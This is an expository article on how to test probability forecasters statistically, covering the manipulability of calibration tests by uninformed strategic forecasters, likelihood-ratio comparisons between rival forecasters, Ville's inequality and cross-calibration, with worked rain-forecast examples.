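# Testing rival forecasters against each other

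## Why testing one forecaster alone fails

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a government falls within the year. A single outcome almost never refutes such a forecast, since a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. Judging whether a forecaster understands the subject therefore requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. Since the early 1980s, statisticians and economists have studied what can be proved from such a record, above all when the forecaster may know nothing and wants to pass for an expert. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, describes the field as "strategic hypothesis testing".

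The best-known results on testing forecasters are negative. If there is only one forecaster and the tester has no independent knowledge of the events, an ignorant but strategic forecaster can pass almost any test that is fair to a knowledgeable one. Much of this changes when two or more forecasters predict the same events.

### The model

Each day, a forecaster announces the probability of an event, such as rain, and then the event either happens or does not. The outcomes follow a true distribution P, which gives the probability of the event each day given everything that has happened so far. P can be any distribution. For example, the chance of rain may depend on yesterday's rain, on the date, or on a pattern that appears once and never returns.

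The tester sees the forecasts and the outcomes, and has no prior belief about P, the process that generates the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give two reasonable arguments for this seemingly extreme assumption. First, it is very hard to show that inflation or GDP follows any of the well-behaved processes in textbooks. Second, a tester who knew that P belonged to a simple family, such as independent draws with one fixed probability, could work out P from the data and would not need the forecaster.

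An informed forecaster knows the true probability of the next event given the past, and announces it. This does not require knowing the whole of P in advance. As Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, point out, it is enough to know the right number each day when the day arrives. An uninformed forecaster knows only past events and past forecasts, but may choose forecasts strategically and may roll dice to do it. (The papers mostly say "true expert" and "false expert".)

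A test is a rule that turns the record into a pass or a fail, and the forecaster knows the rule. At a minimum, an informed forecaster should pass with high probability, say 95%, whatever P is. A test is manipulable if an uninformed forecaster can also pass it with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. The only chance involved is then the forecaster's own randomization.

### Calibration, scores and two rain forecasters

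The oldest test in this literature is calibration, the agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 40% of the days given a 40% chance of rain. The calibration score measures how far a forecaster is from this agreement, so a perfect score is zero. It is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days that received it, weighted by how often the forecaster used that value.

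Calibration tests do catch forecasters who are sincere but wrong. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that occurred 12% of the time.

Two other measures grade each forecast separately. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that occurs gets an infinite penalty. With these definitions, lower scores are better. Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief.

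Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether each day has a 90% or a 10% chance of rain. Forecaster A knows which kind of day it is and says 90% or 10%. Forecaster B always says 50%. To fit this to the model, imagine that someone flipped all the coins before the first day and wrote down the results. P is then the distribution given by this fixed sequence of 90% and 10% chances. A is informed because A has read the list, while B is uninformed.

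In the long run half of all days are wet. B gave every one of them 50%, so B is perfectly calibrated. So is A, since nine in ten of A's 90% days are wet and one in ten of A's 10% days. The long-run figures, with natural logarithms for the log score, are these:

| | Forecasts | Calibration score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| B | always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

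Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the gap with an old identity in which the Brier score equals the calibration score plus a refinement score. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days that received the same forecast. A's forecasts separate mostly wet days from mostly dry ones, while B gives every day the same forecast. Separating the days takes knowledge of the weather, but the calibration score measures only how closely each forecast matches how often it rained on the days that received it. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

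That advice is sound for ranking A against B, but it does not help a tester who has only B. If rain really were a fair coin flip every day, nobody could expect to do better than 0.25, so the tester cannot tell whether 0.25 is a bad score without knowing P. A proper score measures how well a forecaster did, not how well anyone could have done. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the log score. The tester does not know its best attainable value, which is the entropy of P, a measure of how unpredictable the events are. They conclude that proper scores can compare two forecasters but cannot validate one.

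A tester cannot distinguish an informed forecaster from B by comparing each one's average Brier score with the average their forecasts imply. A forecast of 90% implies an expected score of 0.09 for that day, and a forecast of 50% implies 0.25. An informed forecaster would pass this test because their actual average would be close to the implied one. B would also pass, because B's squared error is 0.25 whether or not it rains, which matches the implied score exactly on every possible sequence of weather.

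### Passing on purpose

B's calibration is partly due to luck. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain quickly fails the calibration test, but a strategic forecaster adjusts its forecasts to try to pass.

Olszewski and Sandroni work through a small case in which the test requires only that the average forecast be close to the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass without learning anything about rain by keeping a running total of forecasts minus wet days. When the total is above zero, the forecast is 0%; when it is below zero, the forecast is 100%; and when it is exactly zero, the forecast is 50%. The total always stays within half a day of zero, whatever the weather, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency of rain.

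This trick will normally fail a full calibration test, because each run of 0% forecasts continues until it rains and the days given 0% therefore include plenty of wet ones. But no deterministic rule is guaranteed to pass the test. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

A forecaster can get around this by randomising. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes. The weather may even depend on all the earlier forecasts, as long as today's weather does not depend on today's random draw. The technical report came out in 1991, but several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result could not be true, according to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022).

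Hart found a short proof in 1995, and most of the later results use the idea behind it. The proof treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker, who chooses each day's weather to ruin the forecaster's calibration. If the rainmaker had to reveal the whole strategy in advance, including the probabilities behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to a convenient value and announce it. Over enough days, the law of large numbers would make these forecasts approximately calibrated, so every strategy of the rainmaker has a good reply. With a finite number of days and a finite menu of forecasts, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. It says that if every randomised strategy on one side has a good reply, the other side has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing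 anything about the rainmaker.

The amount of data required is moderate. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, where the error is the average distance between forecast and frequency. So 1,000 days are enough for an error of ten percentage points, and 8,000 for five. The minimax argument proves only that a suitable strategy exists, but others have since written explicit procedures, some very simple.

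Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that calibrated forecasts remain calibrated when the error is measured with any other bounded proper score (which excludes the log score). They also show that someone who acts on such forecasts has no regret in the long run, meaning that no rule of the form "when the forecast is 70%, act as though it were 40%" would have done better. But an uninformed forecaster can provide the same benefit, so providing it is not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about what is being forecast.

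### Why a better test does not help

Checking calibration on more sets of days exposes some bad forecasts but doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so a tester who checked only those days would notice the error. The tester could also check days after three wet ones, prime-numbered days, and every other selection that a computer program could make. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can be calibrated on all of these selections at once.

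*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni 2003) extends the argument from calibration to any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days using the recorded forecasts and outcomes. It replaces the calibration score with the probability of passing the test. A forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy is an informed forecaster, and the test is required to pass informed forecasters. Given this requirement, which protects honest experts, a more general minimax theorem shows that uninformed forecasters also have a strategy for passing.

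The rain example shows this without a theorem. If a fair coin flip decides whether each day's chance of rain is 90% or 10%, the record of wet and dry days has exactly the same statistics as a series of fair coin flips. Someone who says 50% every day is informed when rain is a fair coin flip, and no test can distinguish B from that forecaster using only the forecasts and the record of rain. So a test that passes every informed forecaster at least 95% of the time must also pass B at least 95% of the time here, averaged over the lists of days that the coin might have produced.

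Later work closed most of the remaining exits:

- Unlimited data do not help. Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester wait as long as she likes before rejecting, provided that she rejects on the basis of the data and forecasts up to that date. If the informed pass such a test with a given probability, an uninformed forecaster can pass with a probability as close to that as desired.
- Nor does it help to postpone the verdict forever. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, covers tests that judge the entire infinite record, as long as the test is a Borel function, a technical condition that takes in practically any rule one could write down. The exceptions are a test whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, and tests that ask for forecasts of things no finite record can settle, such as whether it will rain infinitely often.
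- Keeping the test secret achieves little, Foster and Vohra argue, if every test the tester might be using passes the informed. The forecaster can treat the secret as a random mixture of known tests, and the mixture is itself a test that passes the informed.

One well-known way out is to require the forecaster to hand over a complete theory on the first day, with a probability for every event after every possible history. The tester can then use what the theory implies about histories that never occurred. Dekel and Feinberg (2006) showed, under an extra assumption from set theory, that there is a test of this kind that passes informed forecasters and that no uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). But forecasters seldom publish complete theories. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni,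 2008) also shows that under any test that passes informed forecasters, an uninformed one can put off rejection for any number of days chosen in advance, so such a test cannot protect a contest with a closing date.

Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, give up on finding out who is informed and instead design contracts under which an uninformed forecaster can do the client almost no harm. Lance Fortnow and Vohra still try to find out who is informed, but they limit the forecaster's computing power. Their test is quick to run, and an uninformed forecaster can pass it only by being able to factor large numbers. Neither approach gives the organiser of an ordinary forecasting contest the verdict they want, based on forecasts and outcomes.

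### What a second forecaster might change

B's record looks different when we compare it with A's. On the days when A said 90%, B said 50%, and it rained nine times out of ten. B's calibration was perfect only when we pooled those days with the others, and A's forecasts let us separate them.

Competition does not necessarily solve the problem. Foster and Vohra note that if a contestant knows both the rival's forecasting method and the rule of comparison, the two together amount to a test that the contestant knows, so the earlier results apply again. Usually, though, a contestant does not know what the rival will forecast. The question is whether this allows a tester who knows nothing about P to use the two sets of forecasts to pick out the informed forecaster, while keeping the promise that an informed forecaster will not fail.

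## Comparing the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened

The tester can pick out the informed forecaster if one of the two is informed and their forecasts differ often enough. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved this for a simple test. For each forecaster, the tester multiplies together the probabilities that forecaster gave to what happened each day, then picks the forecaster with the larger product. If the products are equal, it's a tie.

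Here are five days from the rain example, in which A knows whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10% and B always says 50%:

| Day | A's forecast | Weather | A's probability for what happened | B's probability for what happened | A's product divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | wet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 90% | wet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 10% | dry | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 10% | wet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
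| 5 | 90% | wet | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio in A's favour. It nearly doubles on each day that goes as A expected, and it falls by four fifths on the fourth day, when it rains after A gave rain a 10% chance. After five days the ratio favours A, so A wins the test.

Each product is the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole sequence of weather. Multiplying does not require the days to be independent, because each forecast already takes the past into account. The tester also does not need to know what either forecaster would have said if the weather had been different.

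Many contests already use Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test when they rank two contestants by log score on the same questions. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the forecaster with the larger product has the lower total log score. After the five days A's total is 2.72 and B's is 3.47. The difference, 0.74, is the natural logarithm of 2.1, the ratio of A's product to B's. Ranking by Brier score is a different test and sometimes puts the other forecaster ahead.

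If the tester starts with even odds on whether A's or B's forecasts are the true probabilities, then by Bayes' rule the odds in favor of A after any number of days equal the likelihood ratio. Odds of 2.1 to 1 mean a 68% probability that A's forecasts are the true ones. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) studies a graded version of the test that reports this probability instead of naming a winner. The starting odds concern only the two forecasters, so the tester still needs no opinion about the weather.

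### Why an informed forecaster seldom falls far behind

Suppose A is informed and the rival may use any strategy. Let R be the rival's product divided by A's, so R starts at 1 and a high R is bad for A. If A says 60% today and the rival says 80%, rain multiplies R by 80/60, or 4/3, and a dry day multiplies it by 20/40, or 1/2. Because A is informed, the chance of rain is 60%, so the average multiplier is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1.

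The same thing happens with any other numbers. If the true chance is p and the rival says q, the average multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

When p is 0% or 100%, one of the two terms drops out and the average may be below 1, but never above 1. A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value.

R behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. Fair bets keep the gambler's average at one dollar, and a chance above 1 in 20 of holding 20 dollars would raise it. In general, the chance that R ever reaches c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality, which *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) applies to likelihood ratios in the same way.

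An informed forecaster therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being behind by 20 to 1, however long the contest lasts. This bound holds even if the rival randomises and studies every past forecast and outcome, as long as today's weather does not depend on the rival's random choices. It also holds if the organiser checks the ratio every day and stops the contest as soon as it reaches 20. Such repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary significance test, which requires the organiser to fix the number of days in advance.

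### The theorem

The forecaster who is ahead wins the test, however small the lead. Ville's inequality limits how often the informed forecaster falls far behind, but with c equal to 1 its bound is 100%, so it doesn't show that narrow losses are rare. To show that the informed forecaster usually wins, Al-Najjar and Weinstein needed to show that R falls below 1.

It cannot always do so, because the rival may give nearly the same forecasts as A. Their theorem allows for this. For every error level ε there is a number K such that, for every true distribution P, every strategy of the rival and every length of contest, at least one of two things happens with probability at least 1 − ε:

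- the test names the informed forecaster; or
- the rival's forecasts were within ε of the true probabilities on all but at most K days.

The tester can fix K after choosing ε, before knowing anything about P or the contestants. Feinberg and Stewart single out this uniform bound as an advantage over their own test, cross-calibration. That test also needs only finite time, but may have no single bound that covers every case. Kavaler and Smorodinsky proved a similar theorem for the graded version. If the forecasts differ by at least ε on more than K days, the graded test very likely ends up assigning the informed forecaster a probability above 1 − ε, which hardly changes afterwards.

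An uninformed forecaster can come close to the truth by learning from past outcomes. Suppose it rains with a 30% chance every day, independently. Forecaster A says 30% from the start, while the rival adds one to the number of wet days so far and divides by the number of days so far plus two. The rival's first forecast is 50%, but after a few hundred days it is usually within a few points of 30%. The ratio of the probability A gave to the whole sequence of wet and dry days to the probability the rival gave it therefore grows slowly. Calculated from its average logarithm, the ratio is about 5 to 1 after 100 days and only about 17 to 1 after 1,000. A knew more at the beginning, but by the third year someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could follow either forecaster.

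### Where K comes from

Al-Najjar and Weinstein took the bound from game theory. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had proved it in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), which studies games where one long-lived player builds a reputation. For example, a firm may face a series of customers who don't know whether it is committed to high quality. If it behaves exactly as a committed firm would, customers who expect something else have to keep revising their beliefs, and they can make seriously wrong predictions only a limited number of times. In a forecasting contest, the tester is like the customers and the informed forecaster is like the committed firm.

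Fudenberg and Levine call a non-negative supermartingale active if, whatever has happened so far, the next step has more than a fixed chance ψ of changing it by more than a proportion ψ. They show that for any such process starting at 1, any error level ε and any target level below 1, there is a time K after which the process stays at or below the target forever, with probability at least 1 − ε. The same K works for every process with the same ψ.

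R moves in this way on days when the forecasts differ. Suppose the informed forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and the rival gives it 50%. The true chance of rain is then 60%, and rain cuts R by a sixth. More generally, if the forecasts differ by d, one of the two outcomes has a true probability d higher than the rival's forecast. That outcome's true probability is therefore at least d, and when it occurs it cuts R by at least a fraction d. So ψ depends only on how far apart the forecasts are.

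On other days the forecasts may be so close that R barely moves. Kavaler and Smorodinsky leave these days out and apply the theorem to the rest. They also keep any day on which R has risen by a set proportion since the last day they kept, so that they don't miss a gradual rise over many omitted days.

A process with fair steps can fall because the steps multiply. A gambler who gains 50% on one fair bet and loses 50% on the next has 75% of the original money left. If every gambler starts with one dollar, the average stays at one dollar only because a few become very rich, while the typical gambler goes broke.

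For likelihood ratios, this idea leads to an explicit K. On a day when the true chance is p and the rival says q, the square root of R is multiplied on average by √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)). This is 1 if the forecasts agree, and at most 1 − d²/2 if they differ by d or more. So the square root of R tends to shrink by at least d²/2 on every day with a gap of at least d, and on other days it does not grow on average. After correcting for this shrinkage, we can apply Ville's inequality to the square root. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment of the contest,

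R < e^(−Nd²) / δ²,

where N is the number of days so far on which the forecasts differed by at least d. The informed forecaster is therefore ahead once N reaches 2 ln(1/δ)/d². For δ = 5%, this means 600 days with a gap of at least ten percentage points, 150 days with a gap of at least twenty, or 38 days with a gap of at least forty. The formula contains only δ and d. The weather may follow any pattern and the rival may use any strategy, because each day's calculation used nothing but the two forecasts and the fact that one of them was true.

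### How long it takes to reach 20 to 1

Those are guarantees for the worst case, and a typical contest moves faster. Each day, the logarithm of the ratio in A's favour rises on average by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the difference between the two forecasters' expected log scores, and it is positive unless their forecasts agree. To reach 20 to 1, the logarithm has to rise to ln 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing this by the average daily gain gives the approximate average time:

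| True chance | Rival's forecast | Average log gain per event | Events to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 55% | 50% | 0.0050 | 600 |
| 51% | 50% | 0.00020 | 15,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0031 | 960 |

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives the same formula, with a correction that becomes relatively small as the target odds rise. The correction is noticeable in the rain example. After five days that go as A expects, A leads by only 18.9 to 1, and a sixth takes the lead to 34 to 1, well past the target. Because of this overshoot, the exact average time to reach the target is about nine days. In just over half of all contests, the first six days all go as A expects and A reaches the target on day six.

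Near 50%, the average gain per event is about twice the square of the gap between the two forecasts, so halving the gap quadruples the number of events needed. Near zero, the same gap gives a much larger average gain. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 960 events when the true probability is 1% and the rival forecast is 2%, but about 15,000 when they are 51% and 50%. Reaching 100 to 1 takes only about one and a half times as many events as reaching 20 to 1.

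Days on which the forecasters agree multiply the ratio by 1, so they don't help to show which forecaster is better. If two forecasters agree on nine questions out of ten, a contest between them needs ten times as many questions as it would if they disagreed on every one. An organiser can therefore get a quicker result by asking questions on which the forecasters are likely to disagree. These figures are averages, and a single contest may take much longer because luck makes the difference between the two scores fluctuate.

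### Why the impossibility proof no longer works

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also used their test to explain why an ignorant forecaster can pass when tested alone. The minimax proofs of that result rely on the forecaster having a good reply to every randomised strategy of Nature, the game theorists' name for whatever produces the outcomes.

In the rain example, Nature's strategy is to set the chance of rain by a coin flip and then draw the weather according to that chance. To a tester who sees only B's forecasts and the weather, this looks the same as a single fair coin flip. B's 50% is the correct forecast for such a flip, so it is a good reply to Nature's strategy.

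Any other lottery over distributions also reduces to a single distribution, the average of those it might draw, and the test has to accept that average. Hiding which distribution Nature has drawn therefore makes no difference. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Nature cannot randomise in any meaningful sense when there is only one forecaster.

Suppose a coin flip sets each day's chance of rain at either 90% or 10%, and B forecasts 50% every day. Outcomes alone can't distinguish this from a constant 50% chance of rain, but comparing B with an informed rival, A, can. A knows which chance the coin chose and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly, so B loses. If the chance were 50% every day, A would also forecast 50% and the two would tie.

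No other uninformed forecaster can do much better than B. Whatever probability they give for tomorrow, it will be at least forty points away from either 90% or 10%. Since a coin flip decides which kind of day it is, they have at least an even chance of such an error every day, and knowing A's past forecasts does not help them predict the next flip. Over 100 days, the chance of making fewer than 38 such errors is below 1%. With 38 or more, by the formula for K, they have at most a 5% chance of avoiding defeat. Averaged over all the lists of days the coin might produce, A therefore beats any uninformed forecaster at least 94% of the time.

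Since this probability is an average over lists, every uninformed strategy must lose with at least that probability on at least one list. Feinberg and Stewart describe Al-Najjar and Weinstein's general result similarly, saying that for every strategy of an uninformed forecaster, there is a true distribution under which that forecaster is likely to lose. The result guarantees at least one such distribution for each strategy but doesn't establish how many others there are.

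Foster and Vohra warn that a contestant who knows the rival's method faces a known test again. If the rival is A, knowing the full method means knowing what is on the list. A contestant who knows the list could match A's forecasts every day, but would then be informed too.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem holds for any true distribution P, but it requires one of the two forecasters to know the true probability every day and announce it.

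A knowledgeable forecaster can still score badly by being overconfident. Suppose A still recognises the two kinds of day but says 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 90% and 10%. The outcome A considers unlikely still happens on one day in ten, and the heavy penalty on those days brings A's average log score to 0.692, barely better than B's 0.693. The Brier score would still put A far ahead, at 0.10 against 0.25. If A rounds the forecasts to 100% and 0%, the first surprise reduces A's product to zero, and no later success can restore it. This is fair to an informed forecaster, who would never give 0% to something that can happen, but it is hard on a knowledgeable person who rounds.

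The test still compares the contestants when neither is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky give the example of a fair coin for which one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. The test favours the first, whose forecast is closer to the true 50%, and by the formula above the odds reach 20 to 1 after about six flips on average. It would be a serious mistake to read these as 20-to-1 odds that the leader's forecasts are true, because the Bayesian calculation assumes from the start that one of the two forecasters is right, and no amount of data can correct that assumption. Feinberg and Stewart add that the test offers no protection when all the contestants are strategic and none is informed.

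The same caution applies when a contestant falls far behind. If A trails by 20 to 1, Ville's inequality makes that good evidence that A is not informed, but it is not evidence that the rival is informed. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) describes a related case where a test correctly rejects a strict hypothesis that favours one forecaster, even though that forecaster is generally the better of the two.

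An uninformed forecaster can beat an informed one on this test. This can happen if their forecasts differ on only a few days and the uninformed forecaster is lucky on those days, because a lead of any size is enough to win.

A tester with only one forecaster could supply the rival forecasts. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, proposes a likelihood test based on the tester's prior beliefs, updated as outcomes come in. According to those beliefs, the test is very likely to distinguish informed forecasters from uninformed ones. But it is not guaranteed to pass every informed forecaster, because it rejects them when the tester would have learned the true probabilities quickly without their help. It also requires the tester to have a prior about P, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein's contest does not.

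## Checking each forecaster given what the rival said

B looked perfectly calibrated until we sorted the days by A's forecast. Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test uses this kind of sorting. The tester checks each contestant's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the contestants give. Each contestant passes or fails, so the test can pass several contestants or none.

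### How the test works

The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into n equal intervals, where n is at least five. Each day, all contestants simultaneously announce the interval they think contains the chance of rain. Afterwards, everyone sees the weather and all the forecasts. A day's forecast profile is the combination of intervals the contestants announce.

The tester sorts the days by profile and calculates how often it rained in each. A contestant passes if the frequency of rain ends up inside that contestant's own interval in every profile that keeps recurring, and fails otherwise.

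To write this as a formula, number the intervals from 1 to n, starting at the bottom. In profile l, contestant j announces interval number l_j. Let f_l(T) be the share of wet days among the days with profile l up to day T. Contestant j passes if, for every profile l that recurs forever,

lim sup (T → ∞) | f_l(T) − (2l_j − 1)/(2n) | ≤ 1/(2n).

The fraction (2l_j − 1)/(2n) is the midpoint of the contestant's interval, and 1/(2n) is half the interval's width. With five intervals, for example, the top one has a midpoint of 0.9 and a half-width of 0.1. The formula uses a limit superior because the frequency may never settle on one value. It can keep moving within the interval, as long as the distance by which it ever falls outside shrinks to zero.

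In the rain example with five intervals, A announces either 80–100% or 0–20%, and B always announces 40–60%. These are the long-run results:

| Days counted | Share of all days | Frequency of rain | A's interval | B's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days, B tested alone | 100% | 50% | – | 40–60%: inside |
| A announces 80–100% | 50% | 90% | 80–100%: inside | 40–60%: outside |
| A announces 0–20% | 50% | 10% | 0–20%: inside | 40–60%: outside |

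B passes when tested alone but fails on both profiles when tested with A. A forecaster who passes cross-calibration also passes ordinary calibration, because the overall frequency of rain for any forecast is an average over the profiles that contain it.

Feinberg and Stewart illustrate the test with forecasts of unemployment. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise, and another gives 30% for the same months. The frequency of rises in those months cannot be both 40% and 30%. If this disagreement recurs forever, at least one of the two must fail, whatever happens to unemployment. But the intervals have to be narrow enough to separate the two forecasts. With only five intervals, both forecasts fall in the 20–40% interval, and both forecasters could pass.

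Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, describe the same property using conditional probabilities. For yes-or-no events, a forecaster is cross-calibrated if the probability of the event, given everyone's forecasts, equals that forecaster's own forecast. If A is cross-calibrated, someone who has heard A's forecast learns nothing more about the event from B's, but someone who has heard only B's can still learn a lot from A's. They also show that a cross-calibrated forecaster's expected score is at least as good as any rival's under every proper scoring rule. The rival's shortfall has two parts, one for having less information and one for being miscalibrated.

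### Why an informed forecaster passes

Feinberg and Stewart prove in Proposition 1 that an informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the true distribution is and whatever the other contestants do. This holds even if the others randomise and know which contestant is informed.

A's rival, B, has some influence over A's record, because B's forecasts help determine each day's profile. If B could announce 60–80% on exactly those of A's 90% days that turn out dry, one of A's profiles would contain only dry days, and A would fail. But B has to announce a forecast before the weather happens, and the chance of rain on each of these days is 90% whatever B announces, so B has no way to tell which days will be dry.

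By the law of large numbers, the frequency of rain in a recurring profile approaches the average of the true chances on the days when it occurs. Each true chance lies in the interval A announced, so their average does too. Since there are only finitely many profiles, A passes in all of them at once with probability one. Feinberg and Stewart adapted this argument from a proof about a single forecaster that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982.

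In the likelihood test, an informed forecaster can lose to a lucky rival. Proposition 1 rules this out for cross-calibration, but only if the record is infinitely long. After 100 days, an informed forecaster's frequencies may well lie outside the announced intervals, so the organiser of a real contest has to allow a margin for error.

### Why an uninformed forecaster can rarely keep up

Proposition 2 concerns an uninformed forecaster competing against an informed one. Whatever strategy the uninformed forecaster uses, even a randomised one, they fail with probability one under every true distribution outside a category one set. Such a set is small in a topological sense that the next subsection explains.

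The proof begins with the same observation as the unemployment example. Call two forecasts close if their intervals are the same or adjacent. Suppose that on infinitely many days the contestants' forecasts are not close. There are only finitely many profiles, so at least one profile in which the forecasts are not close must occur infinitely often. The frequency of rain on the days with that profile cannot end up in both intervals, so at least one contestant fails. The informed forecaster passes with probability one, so the rival can pass only if its forecasts are close to the informed forecaster's on all but finitely many days.

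Feinberg and Stewart show that if the rival has some chance of doing this, then after some finite history of weather and forecasts it has at least a 90% chance of staying close forever. If there were no such history, the rival would always have more than a 10% chance of straying at some later time, and so at least a 5% chance of straying before some fixed date. The same would be true again after that date, and so on. The chance of getting through k such periods without straying would be at most 0.95^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

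There are only countably many finite histories, so we can deal with them one at a time. For each history, we consider all the true distributions under which the rival then has at least a 90% chance of staying close forever. We can leave any of these distributions unchanged for the next thousand days. On the following day, we set the chance of rain to either 0% or 100%, whichever the rival is less likely to be close to, given the weather so far. With five or more intervals, no forecast is close to both, so the rival has at most a 50% chance of being close that day.

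The altered distribution is therefore outside the set, although it agrees with the original for a thousand days, and the same would be true if we had waited a million. Slight variations of the altered distribution are outside the set too, because the rival would probably also stray under them. The set of distributions that suit the rival after a given history is thus full of gaps, and the proof needs only countably many such sets to cover every case in which the rival might pass.

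Randomising is enough to pass an ordinary calibration test, but it doesn't help here. The rival must be close to the true chance on nearly every day, and randomising doesn't reveal the true chance.

### What category one means

A set is nowhere dense if every region of the space contains a smaller region with no members of the set. A category one set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. For example, each fraction on the number line is nowhere dense by itself, and there are countably many fractions, so the set of all fractions is category one, even though every interval contains fractions.

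True distributions count as near each other if they give nearly the same probabilities to everything that can happen up to some distant date, even if they differ completely after that.

Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, brought this notion into the study of forecasters because no test can be perfect. Suppose someone predicts a series of fair coin flips, and the test passes this prediction on some particular sequence of heads and tails. If the true distribution produces exactly that sequence with certainty, the wrong prediction is sure to pass. The tester can only hope that few true distributions allow this. Measuring how few would normally require a probability measure over distributions, but the tester has no prior, and the set of all distributions has no uniform measure. A topological definition of smallness requires only knowing which distributions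 are near each other.

A set that is small in this sense can still be very probable. Dekel and Feinberg give the example of all sequences of coin flips in which the share of heads tends to a fixed value, such as 50%. Consider the sequences whose share of heads stays between 40% and 60% from day 1,000 onwards. Any finite beginning can be followed by enough tails to take the share below 40%, so this set is nowhere dense. The same holds for any other starting day. Every sequence whose share tends to 50% belongs to one of these countably many sets, so these sequences form a category one set, even though a fair coin produces one of them with probability one.

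By similar reasoning, the share of heads swings forever between nearly 0% and nearly 100% in every sequence outside a category one set. "Most" sequences in this topological sense therefore look nothing like coin flips or any weather record.

If we assume the continuum hypothesis, any theorem that involves only category one sets, sets of measure zero and pure set theory remains true when we swap the first two terms. But a set that is small in one of these senses need not be small in the other. Dekel and Feinberg accept that category one is not unequivocally the right notion of smallness for testing predictions.

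The exceptions in Proposition 2 include some of the simplest distributions. If rain is a fair coin flip every day, B passes, and the proposition gives an organiser who thinks this is likely no reason to change their mind. The forecaster from the previous section who learns the chance of rain from past days passes whenever that chance is the same every day, whether it is 3% or 70%. All of these distributions, probably the first ones a statistician would try, belong to a single category one set.

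More data cannot settle whether the true distribution is one of the exceptions. For any distribution, there is another that agrees with it for a million days and gives a 50% chance of rain every day after that, and B passes under the second distribution.

The proof also gives a result that does not depend on category one. With probability one, an uninformed forecaster who passes alongside an informed one has announced the correct interval or an adjacent one on all but finitely many days, and by this standard deserves to pass.

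### Why calibration alone also counts as good

Dekel and Feinberg call a test good if informed forecasters pass it with probability one. Anyone who follows a fixed wrong distribution must also fail with probability one, except when the true distribution belongs to a category one set.

Feinberg and Stewart's Proposition 3 shows that ordinary calibration is good in this sense. For any forecaster who follows a fixed distribution, the weather sequences on which that forecaster is calibrated form a category one set. After any finite beginning, it could rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and the forecaster would fail.

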